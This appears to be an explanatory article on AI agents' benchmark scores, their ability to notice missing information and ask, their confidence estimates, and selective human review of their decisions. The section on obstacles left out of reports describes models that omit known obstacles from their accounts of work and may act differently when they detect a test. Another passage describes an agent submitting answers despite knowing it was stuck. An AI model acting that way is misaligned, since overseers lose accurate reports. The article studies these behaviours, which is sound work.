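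The comparison is imperfect because more than the model changed between the two dates. Agents now run in better harnesses, and Anthropic's figure is for high effort. Effort alone can change scores a lot. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of data work in large companies, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 27 points higher at the highest effort setting than at low effort. On ShellBench, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra trailed GPT-6 Astra by almost ten points at low effort but led it by two at the highest, so comparing the two generations at a single setting could show either a decline or an improvement.

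Better-controlled comparisons suggest that better models account for a good part of the progress. *PLE* (2026) tested models on 85 physical engineering tasks and ran most of the models in seven harnesses. Claude Opus 5.5 beat Claude Opus 5 in all seven, by 5.8 to 10.5 points, while changing the harness changed either model's score by less than 4 points. On Argo-Bench, GPT-6.1 Sol beat its predecessor, GPT-6 Sol, by 12.8 points on the same tasks (confidence interval 6.8 to 19.1).

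| Test | Older model | Newer model | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Best agent, October 2025 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.5% to 41.3% |
| *PLE*, in Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 40.8% to 50.6% |
| *Argo-Bench* | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | +12.8 points |
| Business cases, complete answers | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-5.4 | 13.2% to 47.6% |
| CL-bench | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | 23.7% to 27.9% |

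Newer models don't always perform better. On CL-bench, GPT-5.2 scored 18.1%, well below GPT-5.1, because it failed to keep track of long arguments and broke rules stated in the material. On the business cases, GPT-5 scored 46.5% for complete answers, and GPT-5.4 scored only about one point higher.

Models that do equally well on one kind of task when given the information they need can also differ widely on another. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 score almost the same on ShellBench, at 62.5% and 61.9%. But in Anthropic's results for the Remote Labor Index, GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%, half of Claude Fable 5.2's score. A model that is good at sorting out a messy inbox may be no better than its rivals at producing finished design work, so an insurer can't assume that the leader on either test will handle its claims best.

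Scores on two other measures have risen quickly. On GDPval, whose prompts supply the context, the best model matched or beat the professionals in just under half of comparisons when OpenAI introduced the test in 2025, and in roughly 74% in the later poster.

METR tracks each model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (2026) put it at up to 27 hours for public models and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly software, and the 27-hour figure comes from a new, harder set with checkable answers. It therefore shows how much work agents can do once somebody has defined the job, but it isn't directly comparable with the 2025 figure because the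 tasks differ. A model also fails half the time on tasks as long as its horizon, which would be too often for work such as claims processing.

The large gains on these tests don't show how much ordinary work resembles them. A freelancer starts as an outsider, so a client who wants a usable result has to put the important facts in the brief. METR and OpenAI also chose tasks that people could specify in advance. Inside a company, an employee often gets a one-line request because the sender assumes she already knows about things like the waiver.

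## Whether agents notice what is missing and ask

A new claims handler who knows nothing about the flood waiver can still ask a colleague before she refuses anybody. An agent with a question tool can do the same, but it has to get four things right:

1. It notices a gap. Several late claims have come from one town, and somebody may have made an arrangement.
2. It works out that it can't close the gap alone. This means searching the shared folder first, because the manager shouldn't have to answer questions that a file would settle.
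3. It asks a precise question. "Has anyone extended the 30-day limit for the March flood?" will probably get the answer. "Is there anything I should know?" may not.
4. It uses the answer and pays the claim.

Researchers test this by removing information from a task and letting the agent put questions to a simulated person who has it.

### How HiL-Bench works

The most detailed test of this kind is HiL-Bench, which Trinh and colleagues at Scale AI published in April 2026. It has 150 software tasks, in which an agent changes a large codebase, and 150 database tasks, in which it writes a query. Annotators took existing tasks and put three to five *blockers* into each, 1,131 in all. A blocker is a gap, ambiguity or contradiction that prevents correct completion until someone resolves it. There are three kinds:

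- **Missing information (42%).** A question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick.
- **Ambiguous requests (36%).** A question asks about countries in the Middle East, and people draw that region differently.
- **Contradictory information (22%).** A question asks about schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

The answers to the blockers exist only in a hidden registry. Reviewers threw out any blocker whose answer an experienced developer could guess, such as that a program should retry three times.

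Agents usually have to start work before they can see what is missing, so they can't ask everything at the start. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the database requests and ask questions but not look at the databases, it resolved 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it could look at them.

A language model plays the person the agent can ask. It compares each question with the registry and returns the stored answer or the words "irrelevant question". It resolves at most one blocker per question and rejects questions that are too broad. In a check against human labels, it recognised 91% of the relevant questions, so a few good ones probably went unanswered. A real manager would be more forgiving and might mention the waiver in reply to a vague question, but might also be unavailable.

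Each model worked under three conditions: the blocked task with nobody to ask, the task with all the missing answers supplied, and the blocked task with the question tool. In the last condition, its instructions said that a knowledgeable person was available. A model passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded, a measure called pass@3.

| Model | Tasks | Full information | Deciding when to ask |
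|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7% | 35.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 86.0% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Software | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software | 67.3% | 2.0% |

Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if models solved it at most 5% of the time without asking and at least one model usually solved it when given all the answers. This selection built a large drop in success into the test, so the size of the drop can't show how often real requests contain blockers.

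The models recovered little of the loss by asking, a result the selection didn't fix in advance. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 43% of its full-information score on database tasks and 14% on software tasks, while GPT-5.4 reached 20% and 2%.

The software scores are probably lower because models have been trained on so much ordinary programming that they fill gaps with common practice, which looks reasonable but is wrong for the project. An undefined business term in a database question is easier to recognise as a gap.

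By that reasoning, it would be even harder to notice that the flood waiver is missing, because the insurer's manual gives a complete rule with a number in it, while "quick pit stops" visibly lacks a definition. HiL-Bench also excludes requirements that no reasonable engineer would think to ask about, so it might exclude a waiver announced in a meeting. But a handler who had read the news about the flood might well think to ask about a waiver.

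### Scoring the questions

HiL-Bench also scores the questions themselves. *Question precision* is the share of an agent's questions that target a real blocker, and *blocker recall* is the share of the blockers that it resolves by asking. *Ask-F1* combines the two in a harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the smaller number:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an agent faces five blockers and asks 50 questions, four of which hit a different blocker each. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%:

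2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / (0.08 + 0.80) ≈ 14.5%

An ordinary average would give this agent 44%, so it could earn a respectable score by pestering people.

| Model | Tasks | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
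| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Software | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

The GPT models asked decent questions, but fewer than two per task. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, and nearly two-thirds of them were not about the missing information.

Ask-F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which may not be what a company wants. For example, an insurer should care more about recall if a needless question takes a minute but a wrong refusal loses a customer. On the software tasks, Claude had the lowest Ask-F1 of the four models but the highest pass rate, though that rate is based on only about 14 passes, so it doesn't prove much.

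### Why a few missed blockers ruin a task

A recall of 61% sounds tolerable until one remembers that an agent has to resolve every blocker in a task to pass it. The average task has 3.8 of them. If Claude's chance of catching each one is independent of the others, it clears them all in a single run with a probability of

0.61^3.8 ≈ 0.15

The published pass rates allow three attempts, and 1 − 0.85³ is about 39%, almost exactly Claude's score on database tasks. The match is partly luck, because the calculation assumes that Claude always finishes the job once it has the answers and that missing a blocker once doesn't make Claude more likely to miss it again.

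The same calculation greatly underestimates GPT-5.4's pass rate. The model's recall of 22.7% predicts a pass rate of about 1% in three attempts, but the actual rate was 17.3%. Presumably it asked about everything in some tasks and almost nothing in others.

The 15% figure is the more relevant of Claude's two for a company, because an insurer that runs a claim three times still has to know which result to believe. An agent would need a recall of about 97% to clear 3.8 independent blockers in 90% of single runs.

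### What agents did instead of asking

Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed runs. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs without noticing a problem. When asked to find mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. In another task, it wrote a query that relied on a database column even though the business notes explicitly stated that the column didn't exist. The second error wasn't a failure to ask, because the agent already had the information.

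Claude explored for much longer and was the only model that sometimes stated that a task was infeasible. The paper emphasises that Claude recognised it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway in 45% of the failures where agents pursued the wrong goal or made something up. But that is only nine of 20 runs, and Claude had no question tool in those runs. The share was still 40%, or eight of 20 runs, when it could ask, which is stronger evidence that noticing a gap doesn't guarantee a question. Joren and colleagues similarly found that models often answer when they should decline.

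Asking good questions doesn't guarantee a good result either. Scale Labs' current leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, gives Gemini 3.1 Pro an Ask-F1 of 43% and GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model, 30%. GLM got fewer answers but made better use of them, so each model passed about 20% of the tasks.

### Training and instructions

Agents can learn to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open-weight model, by rewarding useful questions. The model gained 0.3 points for a question that found a blocker and lost 0.1 for one that was irrelevant or repeated. At the end, it gained up to one more point, depending on the share of blockers it had found.

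These numbers set how sure the model must be before a question is worth asking. Ignoring the final bonus, a question with probability p of hitting a blocker pays on average if

0.3p − 0.1(1 − p) > 0, or p > 25%

In a task with four blockers, each one the agent finds also adds 0.25 to the bonus, which lowers the threshold to about 15%. An employer's threshold could be far lower. If a question costs £5 of the manager's time and a wrong refusal costs £500, the agent should ask whenever the answer has more than a 1% chance of preventing a wrong refusal.

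The training raised precision, recall and pass rates on both kinds of task. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions about software, and the reverse held too, though the gains were smaller. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve. That may be right, but every training task contained at least three blockers, so the model could also have learned that there is always something to ask. Either lesson would carry over to the other domain. The evaluation used only 30 held-out tasks per domain, which is enough to show that training helps but not to measure precisely how much.

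Whether agents ask questions also depends on their instructions and harness. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in harnesses that developers actually use. With the default settings, Codex running GPT-5.5 passed 7% of the tasks and Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 passed 3%. The agents hardly used the built-in question tools, in some cases because the harness discouraged or prevented questions once the agent had begun to write code.

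The researchers then added their own question tool and much firmer instructions. Codex asked nearly ten times as many questions when told that it must ask and would fail if it didn't, and it passed 53% of the tasks. Claude Code never got above 15%. Orders to ask affected it less than the removal of an instruction that let it skip a question if it thought the code contained the answer. The new instructions said that even implicit answers in the code weren't good enough.

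That rule suits HiL-Bench, where the code never contains the answer to a blocker. In an ordinary office, an agent following it would keep bothering people with questions it could look up itself.

### Newer models

The gap has narrowed a lot since April. These are some of the scores that Scale Labs listed in early December 2026, all from the same harness, with margins of error of about four to six points:

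| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 9.67% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 39.67% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.00% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.32% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.33% |
| Muse Wonder | 79.67% |

The scores appear to be pass@3 over all 300 tasks. They aren't comparable with those in the original paper, which gave Claude Opus 4.6 a combined 24%, but scores within the list show clear improvement. The paper's results are badly out of date as a description of current agents.

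Allowing three attempts makes the agents' scores higher than their single-run success rates. If every task were equally hard for Muse Wonder, it could score 80% over three attempts with a success rate of only about 41% per attempt. Tasks differ in difficulty, so its single-run rate is probably higher, between 41% and 80%. The list also has no full-information scores for the new models, so it is unclear how many of their remaining failures come from not asking. Since 200 of the 300 tasks are public, some models may have been trained on them or on similar tasks.

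Developers now advertise their agents' ability to notice missing context and ask for it. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as filling routine gaps from context and asking "focused questions when the answer could change the outcome". In Codex, it can continue with other work while it waits for a reply. If nobody replies, it makes sensible assumptions about small matters but holds back on consequential decisions. This depends on the agent knowing which decisions are consequential.

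### Asking only when it helps

An agent at work also has to avoid asking questions when a request is complete. HiL-Bench can't test this because every one of its tasks has something missing. *CLEAT* (2026) tested a trained agent on a mix of vague and complete instructions. The agent asked a question on 85.6% of the vague ones and decided correctly whether to ask on 83.95% of all instructions. The overall figure is lower, so the agent must have done worse on the complete instructions, asking needlessly on more than 16% of them. At an insurer with 1,000 claims a week, most of them straightforward, that would be well over a hundred unnecessary questions.

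A question is also wasted if the person can't answer it. Someone who reports a software fault can describe what she saw on the screen, but probably not which function to change. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask relevant questions that the user can answer. The model matched GPT-5's success rate on underspecified software tasks, at 36.8%, while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. It asked them all before starting work, which is convenient for the user, but HiL-Bench suggests that many gaps aren't apparent that early.

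Some of the disagreement about how well agents ask comes from the scoring. *AM-Bench* (2026) runs each task with full instructions and in underspecified versions, and accepts that stopping to wait for a necessary answer can be the right behaviour, whereas an ordinary pass rate counts the unfinished task as a failure. *LHAW* (2026) varies how burdensome a question seems to the agent, which matters because an agent that believes its user hates interruptions may reasonably guess more. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that models used widely different asking strategies on *LHAW*'s 285 altered tasks. Its review of the field concludes that asking recovers only part of the performance lost to missing information.

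An agent can also state an assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) separates research agents that do this from those that ask and those that show no sign of noticing a gap. A line such as "I applied the standard 30-day limit and found no exception for the flood" adds no work for the manager, and anyone who knows about the waiver can correct it at once. Stating the assumption is probably the best option for an agent that works overnight, provided someone reads it before the letter goes out.

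### Obstacles left out of the report

An agent may also run into an obstacle, work around it and not mention it. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the safety results that OpenAI published for two new models in November 2026. The models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

The "Blocker Deception" section of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes agents that left known gaps out of their account of the work. "Deception" is a strong word for an omission, but these agents had found the gap, which is the step that the GPT models mostly failed in HiL-Bench. Mowshowitz, who writes detailed commentaries on such documents, is pessimistic even about the unchanged scores, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6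 Astra of detecting when it was being tested. If it behaves better when tested, omissions could be more common in ordinary use than in the test results.

Suppose the insurer's agent tries to open the mailbox that holds the waiver, is denied access and decides the claim from the manual. A note reading "filed late, refused" wouldn't tell the examiner that anything was missing, but adding that the agent couldn't open the claims manager's mailbox would show her where to look. The insurer doesn't have to rely on the agent to report this, because the harness records every denied request and could print the list beside the decision. The harness couldn't list a gap that the agent never noticed.

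### Correcting the agent in conversation

An agent working alongside a person doesn't have to notice every gap, because the person can see a draft going wrong and supply the missing fact unasked. In January 2026, Anthropic published figures that may show how much this helps. It compared a million chat conversations from November 2025 with a million single exchanges from the API. Claude estimated how long each task would take a person working alone and judged whether the work had succeeded.

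Through the API, success fell from around 60% for tasks under an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more. The fitted line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. In chat, success fell much more slowly, and the line would reach 50% at about 19 hours. Anthropic suggests that conversation breaks a long job into smaller steps and lets users correct course after each one.

This is plausible, but the comparison is too loose to show that conversation explains the whole difference. Users choose which tasks to bring to Claude and probably avoid those they expect it to fail. API customers pick work that suits automation, while chat users pick work that benefits from going back and forth, so the two lines describe different tasks. Anthropic points out these selection effects and adds that users may bring harder versions of a task when a better model arrives.

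The 19-hour figure is also extrapolated far beyond the average chat task, which would take a person 3.1 hours. For API tasks, success supposedly falls to half at 3.5 hours, yet overall success was 49% even though the average task would take only 1.7 hours. This is probably because the line treats each type of task as one point, while the overall figure counts every transcript. Some API transcripts also come from the middle of a longer session. If Claude responded with a sensible question, the answer and the finished work would be missing from the transcript, and the exchange could easily count as a failure.

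A fairer test would randomly assign the same tasks to either a single request or a conversation. Even if conversation accounted for most of the improvement, an insurer that automates its claims couldn't count on that benefit, because nobody talks with the agent while it processes 1,000 claims.

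## How cases are chosen for human review

An insurer can't talk every claim through with its agent, but it can choose which finished decisions a person checks before the letters go out. This is *selective review*: a rule picks some outputs for a person, and the company releases the rest. It has four steps:

1. Software scores each decision for the risk that it is wrong.
2. The company sets a threshold.
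3. A person reviews every decision that scores above the threshold.
4. The company releases the others unread.

The idea is much older than AI agents. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces it to work from 1970 about programs that could decline to classify a doubtful case.

### Setting the threshold

Suppose the penalty for a wrong classification is 1 and the penalty for declining to classify is a smaller amount, k. The best rule is to decline whenever the chance of being wrong exceeds k, as *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible answers and k = 0.2. The program should answer only if one of them has more than an 80% chance of being right. Whether that chance is 88% or 96% makes no difference, so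 the program only has to determine whether it is above the threshold.

Chow's rule puts a fixed price on every declined case. But a human reviewer may also miss the error, so the insurer has to consider four quantities:

- p, the chance that the agent's decision is wrong
- d, the chance that the reviewer fixes a wrong decision
- L, the loss from a wrong decision
- c, the cost of a review

Releasing a decision costs pL on average. Reviewing it costs c, plus the losses from errors that the reviewer misses. Review is therefore cheaper when

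c + p(1 − d)L < pL, or p × d × L > c

If the reviewer fixes 80% of errors, a wrong decision costs $5,000 and a review costs $80, the insurer should review any decision with p above 80 / (0.8 × 5,000) = 2%. A perfect reviewer would lower the threshold to 1.6%, which is Chow's rule with k = c / L. If the reviewer who fixes 80% of errors also made 1% of the correct decisions wrong, at $5,000 each, the threshold would rise to about 3.2%.

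A 2% threshold means the insurer should release a decision only if it is at least 98% likely to be right, which is hard to establish. Even if someone checks 150 decisions from a low-risk group and finds no errors, the group's true error rate could still be as high as 2%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

If the agent gets 5% of claims wrong and the score doesn't help predict which ones, reviewing a claim saves $200 on average and costs $80, so the insurer should review every claim. A score is useful because it can identify claims that are safe enough to release without review.

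Few companies have the staff to review everything. If the insurer can check only 50 claims out of 1,000, it should take the 50 with the highest p × d × L, which may not be the 50 most likely to be wrong. Reviewing a decision with a 30% chance of being wrong and a possible loss of $200 saves only $48 on average. If the possible loss is $50,000, a review saves an average of $400 even when the chance of error is 1%.

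All this depends on good estimates of p. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer. An insurer could use one threshold for refusals and another for payments if its agent is more overconfident about one than the other.

### How many errors remain

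The *residual error* is the share of all cases that are still wrong after review. If reviewers don't introduce new errors, it is

e(1 − r × d)

where e is the agent's error rate and r is the share of its errors that the score flags. Take 10,000 cases with 500 errors, so that e is 5%. With r = 0.7 and d = 0.8, the residual error is

0.05 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.8) = 2.2%, or 220 cases

The reviewers see 350 of the errors and fix 280. They miss 70, and the other 150 never reach them. Perfect reviewers would still leave those 150 errors, while a score that flagged every error would leave 100 if the reviewers fixed the same share of what they saw.

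The formula doesn't show how many correct decisions people have to read to see 70% of the errors. That depends on how well the confidence score separates right decisions from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct decision has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

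The figures below show how AUROC affects the amount of review work for an agent that is wrong 5% of the time. They are a rough guide, based on the assumption that the scores of right and wrong decisions follow bell curves of equal width.

| AUROC | Errors flagged by reviewing 10% of cases | Errors left out of 500 (d = 0.8) | Cases to review to flag 70% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10% | 460 | 70% |
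| 0.58 | 16% | about 440 | 60% |
| 0.70 | 28% | about 390 | 43% |
| 0.85 | 52% | about 290 | 20% |

Choosing cases by a score with an AUROC of 0.58 is only slightly better than choosing them at random. Even at 0.85, which is good by the standards of this research, reviewers have to read a fifth of all cases to see 70% of the errors.

### Signals that a decision may be wrong

A company can base its choice of cases on several signals, alone or together:

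- The agent states how confident it is in its decision.
- The company runs the agent several times on the same case and looks for disagreement.
- A second model, or the same model with new instructions, checks the result.
- Software measures how far the case is from past cases.
- Fixed rules send some cases to a person regardless of the agent's confidence, such as every claim above $20,000.
- A random audit picks cases by lottery.

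Comparing several runs of the same task is a good way to reveal slips. On ShellBench, for example, GPT-6 Astra both passed and failed the same task in about a quarter of its sets of three attempts, so a company that compared the attempts would have noticed that something was wrong. But repeated runs are expensive, and comparing them often works no better than asking the agent how confident it is. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on web research and expert-level questions, measuring disagreement across eight runs per question. The agents' stated confidence was better at identifying failures in web research, while disagreement was better on the expert-level questions.

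Hendrickx and colleagues call rejection based on distance from past cases *novelty rejection*. It needs only the case itself, so the insurer could send a very strange claim to an examiner without running the agent. The survey contrasts this with *ambiguity rejection*, for cases that resemble the training data but for which the model can't determine the right answer. A strange claim may still be easy, such as one for stolen beehives under an unusual policy with clear terms.

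Fixed rules mostly select cases by the size of the possible loss rather than the chance of error. They still apply when an agent is overconfident, and staff can easily understand why a case was sent to them. But someone has to think of each rule in advance.

### How well agents predict their own failures

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested AI agents' stated confidence on 100 difficult coding tasks. A model wrote each code change, then a fresh copy of the same model read the change and estimated the chance that it was right. The copy could explore the code but not run the tests.

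GPT-5.2-Codex predicted that 73% of its changes would work, but only 35% did. Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% and achieved 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% and achieved 27%. A 2025 study by Barkan, Black and Sourbut, which Kaddour and colleagues cite, also found that every model it tested was overconfident.

Overconfidence on its own is fairly easy to correct. If a model estimates 73% when the true figure is 35%, a company can use past results to adjust its estimates, which is called recalibration. But recalibration can't reveal which changes are wrong if the model is equally confident about good and bad ones. These models nearly were, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance.

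The estimates were slightly better before the agents saw any code changes, at 0.53 to 0.64, although the difference could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewing agent. In one task, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the work depended on knowing an exact setting in the Chromium browser. An agent that had read a tidy solution estimated 82%, but the solution failed.

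Telling the second agent to look for bugs helped somewhat. If a company had released only the changes that the agent gave at least a 70% chance of success, it would have flagged 28% of the failed changes with ordinary instructions and 55% when the agent was told to look for bugs. Looking for bugs cost $0.52 per change, compared with $0.23 for the ordinary check.

Part of that gain comes from general pessimism, which also sends more good work to reviewers. GPT lowered its estimates by about the same amount for successful and failed changes. Claude and Gemini lowered theirs more for the failures, which is what a reviewer needs, but the difference was not statistically significant with 100 tasks.

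Agreement between models is also a weak safeguard. In 87% of cases, the three models agreed before starting work about whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Li and colleagues got much better results. They asked five open-weight models to state their confidence at every step while searching the web or answering expert questions. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85 at the end of a run. Halfway through, neither it nor any of the four other signals they tracked averaged more than 0.60.

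Agents often changed direction during a run, which helps explain the weak early signals. In the English web-research tasks, 87% of runs had at least one detectable change of approach, and the average run had 8.5. An agent's doubts about a search it is about to abandon are weak evidence about its final answer. Li and colleagues therefore recommend waiting for the final confidence before deciding whether to restart. An insurer can similarly hold each letter until the agent has finished, but that won't help if the agent pays money or deletes a record along the way.

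Differences between the tasks may partly explain the gap between 0.85 and the coding results. A web-research question often lists several clues, so an agent that finds a person who fits all of them has good reason to be confident. But a code change can look complete and still fail a test the agent has never seen. A claims decision may be more like a code change, because a letter that correctly quotes the manual looks finished even if the decision is wrong.

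Training can improve self-assessment. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small Qwen agent for step-by-step confidence that matched the eventual result. The reward was

1 − (confidence − result)²

where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The agent earns most on average by stating its true chance of success. If that chance is 30%, saying 30% pays better than saying 0% or 100%.

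| Tasks | AUROC before training | After training | Step number and output length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household chores | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Text adventure games | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Online shopping | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Such scores need to be read with caution because, as the last column shows, a simple formula that ignored the agent's confidence did better than the trained agent on two of the three kinds of task. Once Hathidara removed the influence of step number and length, the trained agent scored 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, so it had learned something beyond those two factors, though less than the unadjusted scores suggest. In live tests, the agent could predict from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it had more trouble distinguishing good and bad attempts at the same task.

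A company can also train a separate model to judge the agent's work. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), from Salesforce AI Research, describes a simple model that uses features of the agent's whole run. The paper reports that this model consistently beat strong alternatives on eight benchmarks.

Better agents haven't reliably become better at recognising their failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Recent models' stated confidence matched their average success much more closely than older models' did. They also got better at telling their successes from their failures on simulated customer service, but not on GAIA's general-assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse.

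Some of the closer match between agents' confidence and their success rate could arise even if agents can't tell which tasks they failed. An agent that always says it is 90% sure is calibrated if it succeeds 90% of the time, but a reviewer can't use that confidence to find the 10% of tasks that failed. The customer-service result also comes from only 26 tasks, after faulty ones were removed, and none of these studies covers GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.

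### Combining signals and accounting for the reviewer

Joren and colleagues combined two signals in a method called *selective generation*, in which a system answers some questions and withholds the rest. They could have withheld every answer for which the supplied material was insufficient, but models still got 35% to 62% of those questions right. The method works as follows:

1. A small model labels the material sufficient or insufficient.
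2. The answering model estimates the chance that its answer is right.
3. A logistic regression, a standard formula for turning several inputs into a probability, combines the label and the estimate into a risk of a wrong answer.
4. The system withholds any answer whose risk is above a chosen threshold.

A stricter threshold raises accuracy but lowers *coverage*, the share of questions the system answers. On questions that often require combining facts, Gemini 1.5 Pro at about 70% coverage was over five percentage points more accurate with both signals than with its own confidence alone. Gemma, a smaller model, gained more than ten points at the strictest settings. On a harder set of questions, the sufficiency label had no weight in the regression for Gemma, so adding it didn't help. These are 2024 models, but the method works with any model.

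A company could send the withheld answers to a person, but the sufficiency label wouldn't catch the flood claim because the manual seems to settle it.

These methods estimate the chance that the agent is wrong but not whether the reviewer would do better. *Learning to defer*, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), takes both into account. Training penalises the system for its own mistakes on the cases it keeps and for the person's mistakes on the cases it hands over. The system therefore learns to keep a hard case if the person would be more likely to get it wrong.

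In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more answer the model can choose. With enough data, their training method leads to the best possible rule, which is to defer when the person is more likely than the model to be right.

Suppose an insurer's AI agent has a 70% chance of being right about each of two claims, one for storm damage and one for a boat engine. The human examiner is right about storm damage 95% of the time but about boat engines only 60% of the time. Chow's rule treats the claims alike because it considers only the agent's confidence. Learning to defer sends her only the storm claim, because it also considers how likely she is to be right. To train such a system, the insurer needs a record of her decisions on many cases with known correct answers, and it has to collect a new one when she leaves.

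### Errors that look ordinary

All of these scores work only if wrong decisions look different from right ones. When an agent makes a mistake because nobody told it about an exception, its decision may look the same as a right one.

An insurer might be about to refuse 1,000 late claims that look the same on the form, ten of which fall under an unrecorded waiver. The best estimate from the form is that each refusal has a 1% chance of being wrong. That estimate is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish the ten from the other 990. Because 1% is below the 2% threshold for human review, the insurer releases all 1,000 refusals, including the ten wrong ones.

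The other signals have the same weakness. If the agent is run eight times, it reads the same manual and refuses the claim each time, and a second model with the same files would probably agree. Checking how much the claim differs from past cases doesn't help, because late claims are common. A rule that sends large claims to review would include a flood victim's claim only if it happened to be large.

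Hendrickx and colleagues mention facts about a case that the model doesn't receive ("missing features") as one cause of ambiguity. If the insurer's records showed that staff had paid some late claims and refused others that looked identical, a trained model could learn to treat such claims as doubtful, but a new exception wouldn't yet appear in those records.

The claims may still look unusual as a group, for example if 40 late claims come from one town in a week. The insurer could count refusals by place and reason and have someone investigate a sudden rise, even though no single claim deserves a high score.

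As agents improve, hidden exceptions can make up more of the remaining errors. Suppose 300 of the 500 errors in the earlier example are slips, and the score flags 70% of them. The other 200 come from hidden exceptions, and the score flags only 10% of those, the same rate as for cases in general. Overall, the score flags 46% of errors, and 316 remain after review. If a better model eliminates 250 of the slips, the agent makes half as many errors, but the score flags only 22% of them, and 206 remain after review.

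The insurer might not notice, because its review records contain only the errors that reached a reviewer. It could see fewer errors every month and conclude that hardly any were left.

### The MASAI breast-screening trial

The strongest evidence that a risk score can direct human attention well comes from medicine. In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this double reading or to a system in which AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. In the AI group, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

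*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports how many cancers the radiologists found and how many readings they made. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the *interval cancers*, those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

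| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000 women) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

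With the system, the radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with no significant rise in false alarms.

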